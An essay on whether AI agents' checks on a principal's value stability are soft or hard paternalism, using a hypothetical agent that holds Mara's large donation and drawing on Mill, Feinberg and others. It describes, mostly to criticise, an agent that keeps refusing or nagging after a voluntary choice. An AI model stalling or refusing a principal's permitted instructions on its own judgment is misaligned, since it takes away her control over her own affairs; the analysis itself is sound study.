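# Whether AI Checks on the Stability of a Person's Values Are Soft or Hard Paternalism

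## What a value-stability check is and what counts as paternalism

A value-stability check is a rule that requires an AI to question, delay or refuse an instruction when its principal's values appear to have changed abruptly or through outside influence. The principal is the person the AI acts for and whose instructions it should follow. A chatbot that only answers questions has less need of such a rule than an AI agent, which can move money or sign contracts in its principal's name, because some of the actions an agent might take on a bad instruction are irreversible.

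Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is a standard example. A value-stability check appears to be another, because it puts software between a person and what she has just asked for, and does so for her sake. How objectionable this is depends on whether the paternalism is soft or hard. Soft paternalism interferes only to find out whether a choice is informed and voluntary, or to stop one that is not, and few people object to it. Many people do object to hard paternalism, which interferes with informed and voluntary choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, includes among its open questions when an AI may, for the sake of a user's longer-term good, "constrain, redirect or resist" what she says she wants.

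### Where the worry comes from

Machine-learning systems tend to work on inputs like their training data, but they often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on ones designed to fool them. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argues that human values probably have the same weakness, because they formed in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. Even a well-meaning AI that works as intended could take people outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral sense could adjust, or pleasures that some part of them cannot resist. It could also respond to a sincere request for a moral argument with one that is very persuasive but wrong.

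Other AIs may try to manipulate people, and Dai thinks manipulation is easier than defending against it. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has started doing what the manipulator wanted, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that. A value-stability check is an attempt at defence, so it has the same problem.

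Slow, explicit reasoning sometimes catches what quick judgment misses, but people are good at reasoning their way to what they already want to believe, and then both kinds of thinking go wrong in the same direction. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai (2025) lists intentional and unintentional manipulation by AI among the problems he thinks too few people understand. He also lists the chance that power granted by AI will corrupt human values, or perhaps just reveal what people were like all along. That second possibility should concern anyone who designs a check, because a corrupted value and a newly revealed one can look identical from outside.

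Some evidence suggests that software already shifts what people feel and want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotions are very different from settled values, so the experiment supports Dai's argument only weakly. Kanwal and Tran's broader point, that people partly construct their preferences by acting, choosing and using tools, is harder to dismiss, and they cite decades of research for it. If they are right, people's values are normally subject to outside influence, and a check that flagged every trace of it would go off constantly.

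### Mara's order and the parts of a check

Suppose an AI agent manages Mara's $200,000 in savings. She orders it to give $120,000 to a movement she rejected a year ago. The agent puts the order on hold and questions her.

There are three versions of how Mara changed her mind. In the first, her new enthusiasm for the movement followed a new setting on her brain stimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to part of the brain. In the second, she has spent months talking to a persuasive chatbot that favours the movement. In the third, she read about the movement, thought it over and decided that she had been wrong.

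Mara's agent is somewhat ahead of common practice. *From Information to Delegation* (2026), a study of how consumers use conversational AI for financial matters, found that the AI often shapes their judgment but rarely carries out the decision. The stimulator is more realistic than it sounds. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes AI agents that would read a patient's brain signals and adjust a stimulator in real time. In Mara's case, AI would then be involved both in adjusting the stimulator and in checking whether her values are stable.

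A check on her order has four parts.

The **trigger** is whatever sets off the check. Kanwal and Tran model a person's preferences as a hidden variable that an AI has to infer from behaviour, feedback and language, so a trigger responds to signs of change. If the agent only compares today's order with last year's rejection, all three versions of Mara set off the check equally. If it looks for abrupt change, it may detect the effect of the stimulator but miss that of the chatbot, which took months. Only a trigger that depends on causes can distinguish the chatbot's influence from that of the reading, and the agent needs to know a lot about Mara's life to apply it.

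The **standard** is what the order has to satisfy before the agent will carry it out. One possible standard is that the order fits the values Mara held before. Another is that she gave it knowingly and voluntarily, whatever she used to think. In the version where Mara read and reflected, her order meets the second standard but not the first. The first standard is also vague. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and they point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority when they conflict. Mara's abstract values may not have changed. Perhaps she always cared about the poor and has changed her mind only about who helps them.

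The **response** is what the agent does, which may be to ask a question, delay the order or refuse it. Chatbots already ask such questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, has a category for replies that direct users back to their own values. One of its examples is "How does this align with what you've said you value?" Mara's agent goes further because it holds the money while it asks.

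The **release** is what ends the check. It might be a satisfactory answer, the passing of a day or a doctor's report on the stimulator. Designers can easily neglect the release, but they shouldn't, because a delay without one amounts to a refusal. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* proposes a complete check, in which the AI pauses when it detects confusion or pressure, explains more clearly or asks questions, and goes ahead once the user shows real understanding. Because the standard is understanding, a user who has changed completely since last year still gets what she asked for if she understands it.

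### When interference counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for saying that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing, or omitting, something:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The party does it without that person's consent.
3. The party does it only because it believes that this will improve the person's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

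Dworkin thinks the interference condition is the trickiest. He imagines a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it for that child's benefit. The father's motive is paternalistic, but the child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he interfered with anyone's liberty. Mara has a stronger claim to have been interfered with, because the savings are hers and she engaged the agent to act on her instructions. When the agent holds her order, it interferes with her use of her own savings, though how much this limits her also depends on whether she can send the money another way.

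Mara doesn't have to protest for the consent condition to hold. Dworkin notes that it also holds when a person neither consents nor refuses, for instance because she doesn't know what someone is doing to her. So a check that a company silently installs can be paternalistic even if Mara never notices it. If she switched the check on herself last year, it may not be paternalistic, which is a reason to treat consent given in advance as a separate problem.

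Whether a hold is paternalistic also depends on its motive. If the company behind the agent holds large transfers only because fraud costs it money, or because it suspects the movement of violence, the hold is not paternalism, though it may annoy Mara. Dworkin concedes that the word "only" in his definition is a problem, since people and legislatures often act for several reasons at once. It is also doubtful that a rule in a program believes anything about Mara's welfare, so it makes sense to look at the purpose for which people wrote the rule. A value-stability check is meant to protect the principal from acting on values that may not be her own, and Dworkin's wording covers that purpose because it mentions a person's values alongside her welfare.

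In the simplest case, Mara never agreed to any check and the rule exists only for her sake. Holding her $120,000 is then paternalism, but this doesn't settle whether it is soft or hard.

### Mill's damaged bridge

Discussions of soft and hard paternalism usually start with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river."

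In Dworkin's version of the story, there is time to warn the man, but he understands only Japanese and nobody present can make the danger clear to him. A soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him.

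Restraining a man can thus be soft paternalism at one moment and hard paternalism a minute later, solely because of a change in what the person holding him knows.

Pope (2010), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, writes that soft paternalism applies when a person's decision is uninformed, poorly understood, coerced or otherwise not substantially voluntary. His example is an apple that only one bystander knows to be poisoned. If the bystander stops you eating it, he has not stopped you doing what you wanted, because you did not want a poisoned apple. Pope also allows a temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, if it is very probably involuntary or strongly suspected to be. A vague feeling that Mara has been odd lately would not meet that threshold.

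In the stimulator version, the agent has good grounds for suspicion, and a short hold while someone checks the device is about as clear a case of soft paternalism as an AI agent could produce. In the version where Mara read and reflected, a short hold may still be soft if the agent had real grounds for suspicion and was trying to find out what had happened. Once it has found out, it must send the money. If it keeps holding the order because Mara would have hated the gift a year ago, that is hard paternalism. The chatbot version is difficult to classify because months of persuasion are unlike both a faulty implant and her own reading and reflection. The answer depends on what makes a choice voluntary, a question on which the philosopher Joel Feinberg did the most detailed work.

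Mill himself would allow the agent less than this. He permits seizing the man only when the bridge is certainly unsafe. When there is only a danger of harm, he holds that only the person himself can judge whether his reasons justify the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. He makes exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone too excited or absorbed to reflect. Giving away $120,000 is at most a risk, and an agent that can message Mara has time to warn her. Under Mill's rule, it may warn her but must then obey, unless one of the exceptions applies. The stimulator might put her in such a state, but reading a book would not.

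### Three distinctions that answer different questions

Writers on paternalism use several pairs of terms to draw separate distinctions, though these are easily mistaken for a single scale from mild to severe. Whether paternalism is soft or hard depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary. Whether it concerns means or ends depends on what the interference corrects, and whether it is libertarian or coercive depends on how strong the interference is.

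Means paternalism corrects how people pursue their goals, and ends paternalism corrects the goals themselves. In an example from Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. Someone who accepts only means paternalism may restrain him, since he is wrong about a fact. But they must not restrain him if he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, since that would be correcting his values. Suppose Mara wrongly thinks the movement runs hospitals. An agent that holds the transfer to tell her it runs none is correcting her means. If she knows exactly what the movement does and has come to care about it, an agent that delays the transfer in the hope that she will return to her earlier values is correcting her ends.

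A value-stability check is triggered by concerns about a person's values rather than about facts, so it is closer to ends paternalism than most consumer protection is. But it isn't necessarily ends paternalism. An agent that asks only whether the new value is really Mara's, and makes the payment if it is, has not replaced her ends with others.

The line between correcting a person's means and correcting her ends is less firm than the window suggests. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) shows that it depends on how her goal is described. If her goal is for her life to go well, almost any interference counts as correcting her means, but if it is to buy this product today, almost any interference counts as correcting her ends. Mara wants both to do good with her money and to send $120,000 to this movement this morning. A designer who can choose how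 to describe the goal can make nearly any check look respectful.

The remaining distinction is about strength. Libertarian paternalism steers people towards what is good for them by their own judgment, while leaving every option open and easy to choose. Coercive paternalism removes an option or makes it very hard to choose. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides the policy debate this way, with warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment on the libertarian side and mandates and bans on the coercive side. A third camp, the antipaternalists, would at most help people become better at choosing. These positions are general preferences more than strict rules. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says he prefers the libertarian kind but still supports compulsory seatbelts.

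Dworkin doubts that libertarian paternalism is paternalism at all. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, so it does not meet his first condition for paternalism. He suggests that the libertarian kind could just as well be called "benevolence".

Because the pairs are independent, they combine freely. Sunstein imagines a satellite navigation system that forces cars to take the best route, which is coercive and yet corrects only means. The man on the bridge is the important case here. Someone holds him back by bodily force, which is as coercive as interference gets, and it is soft paternalism all the same, because the only purpose is to find out whether he knows about the danger. Mara's agent could land in any of four places:

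| | Option stays open and cheap | Option blocked or costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft:** the agent has good reason to doubt that the choice is voluntary | It asks about the new stimulator setting and sends the money as soon as she confirms the order | It freezes the transfer until a clinic has checked the device |
| **Hard:** the agent knows that the choice is voluntary | It keeps showing her last year's objections to put her off | It refuses to send the money |

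People tend to miss the entry at the bottom left. The agent does nothing forceful there, and Mara can still get her way with one more click. But the agent is now trying to sway her after she has made up her mind, rather than trying to find anything out. If that counts as interference, it is hard paternalism.

### "Soft" does not mean gentle

Many writers would put that entry under soft paternalism, because they use the term for any mild intervention. Sunstein's 2013 article defines soft paternalism as influencing people's choices without imposing material costs on them, and hard paternalism as imposing such costs. Glaeser, in *Paternalism and Psychology*, contrasts "soft" or "libertarian" paternalism with hard measures such as sin taxes and prohibitions. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, which discusses the kind of system that might contain a value-stability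 check, uses "soft paternalism" for an AI that warns of risks or suggests less invasive options without blocking the request. The terms "weak" and "strong" are also used inconsistently, since Dworkin uses them to distinguish paternalism about means from paternalism about ends, while Pope records them as other names for soft and hard.

Pope warns that this confusion can lead a writer to endorse a policy as soft paternalism when it is really hard, or to reject one as hard when it is really soft. Both mistakes are easy to make about Mara. A designer who thinks that soft means gentle could approve the stream of reminders because it uses no force, even though it disregards a decision that the agent knows to be hers. The same designer could mistake a one-day freeze, imposed while a clinic examines a faulty implant, for hard paternalism and reject it.

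A check is soft if it interferes only to find out whether the principal's choice is informed and voluntary, or to stop a choice that is not. A soft check may still be very forceful.

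## When a change of values makes a choice less than voluntary

Whether Mara's agent is acting as a soft or a hard paternalist depends on whether her order is voluntary, so we need to know what can make an order less than voluntary and whether a change of values can. On the soft view, as Feinberg (1986) describes it in *Harm to Self*, a choice that comes from ignorance, coercion, derangement or drugs may be as foreign to the person who made it as someone else's choice. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed. Other people may delay the deal until morning. If he agrees again once he is sober and knows the facts, only a hard paternalist would still stop him.

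Feinberg was writing about the criminal law. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that Feinberg never fully commits to a view on how private individuals may treat each other, and an AI agent is neither a legislature nor a private individual. But a value-stability check needs the part of Feinberg's account that explains what makes a choice voluntary, and that shouldn't depend much on who is considering interfering.

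### The list of defects

Arneson boils the account down to five defects. A choice is less than fully voluntary if the person makes it:

1. under coercion or duress
2. because of a mistake about a fact that matters to the decision
3. in an emotional state that gets in the way of clear thinking
4. through faulty reasoning
5. without considering it carefully

Feinberg's own chart is longer and begins with competence, which rules out infants and people who are badly deluded. It has a separate heading for subtle manipulation, such as subliminal messages, post-hypnotic suggestion and "sleep-teaching". Its last heading covers temporary conditions such as fatigue, rage, mania, pain, drugs and time pressure.

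The chart lists neither a change of values nor disagreement with what one wanted a year ago. It does list haste, but an abrupt change of mind need not lead to a hasty decision. Someone can lose a lifelong conviction overnight and then spend six months working out what to do about it. So a value-stability check is soft only if the change that triggers it is evidence of a defect on the chart.

A defect that counts on one occasion may not count on another. A bad headache may make a person's consent to a complicated contract less than voluntary, but it hardly does the same to her decision to take an aspirin. If every false belief about consequences made a choice involuntary, anyone who gambled expecting to win, and lost, would have gambled involuntarily. Feinberg doubts that anyone can remember many choices of their own that had none of the defects on the chart.

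He had learned this from a mistake. In a 1971 paper he borrowed a strict test from Aristotle, "deliberate choice", which requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. By 1986 he had dropped it. So few everyday choices pass the test that it would justify interfering with a great many risky ones, and soft paternalism would hardly differ from hard paternalism in practice. A designer who made Mara prove that she had reflected at length before every large payment would repeat this mistake.

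### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Feinberg instead uses a sliding standard, under which a choice has to be more voluntary when the possible harm is graver or more likely. It also has to be more voluntary when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can then put things right after misjudging whether the person meant it. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, he is mistaken, but nobody may grab his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what it is.

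On this view, Mara's agent should not delay a $20 gift, even if a faulty stimulator prompted it. A gift of $120,000 is 60 per cent of her savings, and she is unlikely to get it back, so the agent may ask for much more assurance.

The agent may require a more voluntary choice when the stakes are higher, but not because it disapproves of the movement. On Feinberg's account, an observer who demands a more voluntary choice because he thinks the goal isn't worth the risk is judging by his own values. But a choice is less voluntary if the person doesn't know of a safer way to reach the same goal. Suppose the movement would be just as happy with yearly instalments, which Mara could cancel at any time. If she hasn't heard of this option, the agent may hold the transfer until it has told her. If she still wants to give everything today, the agent must make the transfer.

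A standard of voluntariness that rises with the stakes is open to abuse, and some readers think Feinberg abused his own distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to include interference that is really hard paternalism. Feinberg saw that the sliding standard might look like a compromise with hard paternalism. He answered that the soft paternalist is trying to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to risk, and that it is reasonable to take more care over this when more is at stake. That answer holds up, provided that some reply from the person could meet the standard.

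### Whether a voluntary choice has to fit settled values

Feinberg suggests that in most contexts voluntariness may depend mainly on whether an act faithfully expresses the person's settled values and preferences. If so, an order is less voluntary simply because it clashes with those values, and an AI agent that compares a person's order this year with her views last year is checking what a soft paternalist cares about. This idea is the theory's most direct support for calling a stability check soft.

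Feinberg doubted the idea almost as soon as he had stated it, asking what we should say about someone who voluntarily acts out of character. Arneson presses the same objection, that people can voluntarily act against their settled values. A lifelong miser who buys a round for the whole bar, knowing that it isn't like him, has none of the defects on the list. Arneson adds that a person's settled values may include a taste for acting on impulse and a dislike of careful thought. Someone who prides himself on being wild may race his car down a foggy road without thinking. His choice is in character but scores badly for voluntariness.

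Mara may have changed her values rather than acted against them, which makes it harder to say whether her order reflects her settled values. If "settled" means "held for a long time", every convert acts less than voluntarily at first, and Mara's order would become voluntary after enough months even if nothing else changed. If it means "firmly held now", her order may express her settled values perfectly. Choosing between these definitions means deciding whether the earlier or the present Mara has authority.

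Feinberg's account of authenticity counts against simply siding with a person's earlier values. An authentic person, he writes, "can and does alter his convictions for reasons of his own". He contrasts this person with someone whose parents implanted a fixed set of goals in childhood and who can't examine them without powerful guilt. The second person's values are extremely stable, and Feinberg thinks they are less his own because of it.

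He also considers people who are wrong about what they value most. An error that comes from coercion, incapacity or false information makes the choice less voluntary, but if it comes only from trouble making up one's mind, the choice is still the person's own. Even if Mara comes to think she misjudged herself, this wouldn't show that she gave the order involuntarily.

A clash with long-held values can be a reason to look for a defect that makes a choice less than voluntary, but it isn't itself such a defect. The more often people reverse themselves with nothing wrong, the weaker that reason is. Feinberg allows a presumption that an act is nonvoluntary when people rarely choose it on purpose and often do it by mistake, as with putting arsenic on eggs. He allows no such presumption about suicide, because people's reasons for it are too varied. Changes of allegiance seem more like suicide in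 this respect, since people join movements for many different reasons. The size and irreversibility of the gift are a better reason for the agent to ask Mara a question.

### Testing the three versions of Mara

The stimulator version fits the list best. Feinberg imagines a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs and suddenly seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Stopping him does not block his real will. If the new setting has made Mara manic, her order fails to express her real will in much the same way.

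But the implant alone is weak evidence that Mara's choice is less than voluntary. The new setting may have lifted a long depression, letting her care about something outside herself for the first time in years. Feinberg's heading covers circumstances that are *temporarily* distorting, and Mara may live with this setting for decades. He says that we can judge a choice against a normal background or against the person's actual circumstances, depending on our purpose. If a stimulator is part of someone's ordinary life, it would be harsh to treat every mood it supports as an interruption. A changed setting is a reason for the agent to look for mania, confusion or something similar, but it needs evidence of such a condition before it treats the choice as less than voluntary.

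In the chatbot version, months of conversation rule out haste, and nobody has threatened her. If the chatbot told her that the movement runs hospitals when it runs none, she has made a factual mistake. Arneson notes that such mistakes can affect even what people want for its own sake, since some desires last only as long as the false belief behind them. The agent can then hold the transfer, correct the belief and see whether the desire goes away. It should be more careful if the facts are in dispute. Feinberg argues, for example, that a distinguished biochemist who disagrees with the government's laboratories about a drug has a right to make his own mistake while nobody knows for certain who is right.

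If everything the chatbot said was true, it is harder to say what is wrong. In Feinberg's examples of subtle manipulation, the person doesn't notice the influence, whereas Mara read every message. The chatbot may have flattered her or picked times when she was lonely, but Feinberg's list doesn't clearly cover that, so a designer would have to extend it. His portrait of the conformist, who can give no reason for his opinions except that certain other people hold them, helps a little. If the only reason Mara can give for supporting the movement is that the chatbot admires it, the agent has some reason to worry. Even so, Feinberg treats authenticity as an ideal that people meet to different degrees, while every competent adult, gullible or not, has an equal right to run their own life.

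In the version where Mara read about the movement and thought it over, nothing on the list applies. The agent may confirm the amount and make sure she knows she can't get it back, but then it has to send the money.

### Cause, speed and size

Only the cause of the change, not its size or speed, separates the three versions in a way that matches the list of defects. A test of speed would miss the slow chatbot, and it would wrongly classify Mara the reader's change as less than voluntary if one book had convinced her in a weekend.

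Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of essays. She distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value changes by the process that produces them, and she warns about AI that prevents legitimate changes as well as AI that causes illegitimate ones. A stability check based on the speed or size of a change could easily prevent legitimate changes. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences leave out much of what human values contain. If they are right, the agent may learn little about what Mara values, or why, from a large swing in what she orders.

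Outside influence alone can't make a change of values less than voluntary, because on Feinberg's account every self is the product of outside influences and an earlier self, all the way back to infancy. A person also can't examine all her convictions at once, because she needs some of them to reason with, but she can revise some in the light of others. This suggests that a workable test is whether she can say which of her old beliefs led her to the new one. Mara the reader can do this, but not if the stimulator simply switched on her enthusiasm, although she may well invent an explanation.

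There are good objections to judging a change of values by its causes. The agent would have to watch Mara closely to learn them. Causes can also combine. She might have picked up the book because the chatbot recommended it. And a bad origin needn't make a value less than voluntary forever. Someone who learns that a manipulator drew her into a movement may think hard about it and decide to stay, much as Feinberg's drunk agrees again when he is sober the next morning.

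Given that last objection, a designer can use a suspicious cause to justify starting a check, but not to justify continuing it after Mara has learned of the cause and thought again. The speed of the change might still help trigger a check, as an easily detected though unreliable warning sign, but it has no place in the standard for judging whether her choice is voluntary.

### How often AI distorts people's value judgments

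The chatbot version would matter less if chatbots hardly ever affected what people value. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence of how often they do, though it measures something slightly different. Its four authors, two of them at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude assistant from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

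One scale measured the potential for distorted value judgments, or how far users handed over their moral judgments to the AI. A user who regularly asks whether she is a good person rates as moderate, while one who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance rates as severe. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily.

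The researchers also looked for cases in which the potential had become real. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no such signs for value judgments.

This is weak reassurance. The method relied on signs within a single conversation, such as a user saying that she regretted following the AI's advice. Someone whose values had really shifted would have nothing to regret and might be pleased. The researchers also couldn't follow the same person over several months, which is how long the chatbot takes to influence Mara. They say their figures are probably a lower bound.

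Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion about 8 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for software development, so a trigger could use the subject of a conversation as some evidence of risk. Users also gave higher approval ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so an agent that asked Mara whether she was happy with her chatbot would learn very little. But the study counts people who hand over their judgment, which a person can do without changing her values. It doesn't measure how many changes of mind like Mara's come from a chatbot.

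### Examining ends without correcting them

A means paternalist must know a person's ends before he can judge her means mistaken. In an example from Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a means paternalist may make someone wear a seatbelt if she really prefers safety to convenience. But if a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to safety, only an ends paternalist will make him wear a helmet. A value-stability check fits this distinction awkwardly because the preference itself is in question. If the agent takes Mara's old values as her real ends, her new ones will look like an error in pursuing them, and it can correct her ends while treating this as a correction of her means.

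A defender of the check can reply that it is a test of whether the ends are the person's own, not of whether they are good. The stimulator version shows that this is possible, because a clinic can find out whether the device has made Mara manic without taking a view on the movement.

In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because strange values often make people doubt that a choice is voluntary. Feinberg discusses a patient who asks his doctor for a harmful drug and explains that he wants to harm himself. It is reasonable to wonder whether he is ill, but it would be circular to infer illness from his wish alone and then treat his choice as involuntary because he is ill. Without other evidence of illness, the state must leave him alone unless someone else needs protection.

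Designers could test their checks for this fault by reversing the example. Suppose Mara had supported the movement for years and now ordered the agent to cancel a large pledge to it, after the same stimulator setting or the same months of chatbot conversation. If the agent would hold the gift but allow the cancellation, and the difference in stakes doesn't explain why, then the check is based on a judgment of the movement.

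The reply also fails if "her own" comes to mean "what she would want at her best". In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judging a person's values by a wholly external standard from judging them by a standard internal to that person's point of view, which may include their "true" or "ideal" self. An internal standard is more respectful, but an agent that applies it is still telling Mara that her present values are mistaken.

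### Hanna's case for dropping the distinction

All of this assumes that the line between soft and hard paternalism is worth drawing, which the philosopher Jason Hanna denies. According to Cohen's review of Hanna's *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna holds that if interfering with someone would advance her interests, that is always a reason to interfere. He thinks interference is permissible when it is in her best interest overall and wrongs nobody else.

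Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would make them take a safety course first, so that those who ride without a helmet do so voluntarily. Hanna asks what justifies the course for a rider who doesn't want it. If the course is justified because it is good for her, then paternalism isn't especially objectionable. If her wishes settle the matter, then the course is itself hard paternalism, because it overrides her choice about the conditions under which she makes choices. The same problem arises for Mara if she would rather not answer questions about her money.

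His other argument is that defects are everywhere. Decisions to smoke, for example, nearly always involve some poor deliberation, or too little attention to the weight of the smoker's own values. If defects like these justify interference, a soft paternalist can interfere with almost any choice. The sliding standard partly weakens this argument because it doesn't require choices to be perfect. Feinberg thinks many people smoke voluntarily enough, and that the state should keep telling them the medical facts but not ban cigarettes.

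Arneson, who also defends hard paternalism, doubts that voluntariness can matter so much. A choice that barely passes the threshold is fully protected, while one that barely fails gets no protection. He adds that the rule favours people who are already good at choosing, because bad choosers have the most to gain from interference. Pope reports that Feinberg conceded in the last volume of his series that a person's own good is always a slight reason for interfering, though rarely if ever enough to override her autonomy.

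These are mostly arguments that hard paternalism is sometimes justified. They don't show that it is the same as soft paternalism. An agent that holds Mara's money because it doesn't know whether she is manic is doing something different from one that knows she isn't and holds it anyway, even if both are permissible.

Cohen's answer to Hanna explains why the difference matters. He describes a person who wants to run her own life, mistakes included. She doesn't want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than be kept safe by others deciding for her. She may reasonably say that benefits she never agreed to are no reason to interfere with her. Cohen thinks Hanna sets this view aside too early by asking only what best promotes the person's interests. She has a complaint against hard paternalism that she needn't have against a brief check for mania, because if she is manic, she isn't running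 her own life.

But it doesn't resolve the safety course example, and Cohen allows that many soft paternalists may not be anti-paternalist enough. Hanna seems to be right about the rider who understands what the course is for and still refuses it. If Mara, in good health and knowing the risks, tells her agent never to question her gifts, the agent may check that she means it. After that, unless it has a new reason to doubt her, questioning her gifts for her own good would override a voluntary choice.

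## Earlier, present or later values as the standard of judgment

A value-stability check has to compare Mara's order with what she valued before, what she values now, or what she would value after reflection. The agent should keep the $120,000 where it is if it goes by last year's values, but send the money if it goes by today's. Nobody knows what she would want after reflection, so an agent that used this standard would have to guess.

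A person's earlier, present and later values are candidates for the standard by which the agent judges an order. The dispute is about which of these values should be decisive, whatever first drew the agent's attention to the order.

### Mr. R. and his ventilator

Ben-Moshe bases his distinction between internal and external paternalism on a medical case, partly modelled on the actor Christopher Reeve. Mr. R. is forty-two, with a wife and three children. A fall from his horse has paralysed him from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, after his doctors have explained his condition, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks them to disconnect the ventilator. He has full capacity to decide. But two years earlier, thinking about this kind of accident, he had told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never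 prefer death, whatever his physical condition.

An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because she believes the trauma has distorted who Mr. R. is, and he no longer thinks in terms of the values he has long lived by. Another doctor might give blood during an operation to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it, on the grounds that most people in their society think his religion is mistaken. Both want to overrule a patient for his own good. The intern is an internal paternalist because she appeals to what Mr. R. himself would judge under better conditions, while the doctor is an external paternalist because his standard comes from outside the patient.

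Those better conditions could belong to his true self or his ideal self. The true self consists of the fairly stable judgments that a person holds most strongly and that are central to his other values. Evidence about it comes mostly from the past, such as Mr. R.'s conversation with his wife. The ideal self is the present self with a fuller imagination or more consistent judgments, and evidence about it mostly concerns how he would judge in future if he thought further. Suppose Mr. R. wants the ventilator off at once but also says he most wants to see his daughter give birth next month. He can't have both, so there is reason to expect a more coherent view from him later, though nobody can say which wish he would keep.

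An AI agent can easily collect backward-looking evidence, because it has Mara's old messages and payments. But this record may be a poor guide to her values. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 paper on aligning AI with unstable human feedback, warns that models trained on one snapshot of people's preferences may fail to predict their later decisions. Ben-Moshe adds that a person may never have had a core commitment on the matter, or may have changed it. Mara may, for example, have dismissed the movement last year in one irritated message. To get forward-looking evidence, the agent has to talk with her. If she mentions that she also plans to buy a flat with the same savings, the agent can point out that she can't afford both.

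Someone might resent being overruled by a better version of himself as much as by a stranger. For Ben-Moshe, whether the paternalism is external depends on whether the person could come to accept the standard by reasoning from his present outlook. If he could, the doctors are respecting his authority over what he values. If he would accept it only after a blow to the head, or some other change that bypasses his reason, the paternalism is external in that respect, even if the values were once his.

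This test gives an awkward result for the stimulator version. If Mara could recover her old values only by having a clinic reset the device, and not by thinking, holding her to them would seem to be external paternalism. The agent therefore has another reason to look for mania or confusion instead of relying on her old values.

The test also gives the doctors a point at which to stop. If Mr. R. has talked through his situation over a long period and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks they should concede that this may be what he really wants. A doctor who keeps insisting that the true Mr. R. disagrees may be mistaken or bluffing.

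### Whether internal paternalism is soft

Ben-Moshe admits that refusing Mr. R. looks like hard paternalism, since Mr. R. is competent and none of the usual defects distorts his decision. Ben-Moshe rejects the easy reply that Mr. R. is wrong about his values much as the man on Mill's bridge is wrong about the danger, because an external paternalist could say the same of the Jehovah's Witness. He instead proposes widening soft paternalism to cover choices that are not fully a person's own because they fall short of that person's true or ideal self.

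That seems too broad. Feinberg abandoned his early test of voluntariness because so few choices could pass it, and few would match the choices of an ideal self either.

Feinberg's narrower account already lets the doctors wait. Death is irreversible, the injury is a few days old, and pain and shock can cloud anyone's judgment, so the doctors may ask for strong evidence that the choice is voluntary. Feinberg and Ben-Moshe disagree only if the doctors are satisfied that Mr. R. is thinking clearly and still find him out of character. Ben-Moshe's account leaves room to call a further refusal soft paternalism, though he grants that the risks of allowing such refusals may outweigh the benefits. Feinberg would call it hard paternalism.

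### The authority of the present self

Arneson reads Feinberg as giving a person's present self authority over her future. Suppose young adults start smoking because it fits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. When they are older, they will care more about health and less about style. Banning cigarettes to protect their older selves would still be hard paternalism, because the choice to smoke is voluntary enough when they make it. Likewise, a borrower still owes a debt even if she later thinks it unwise.

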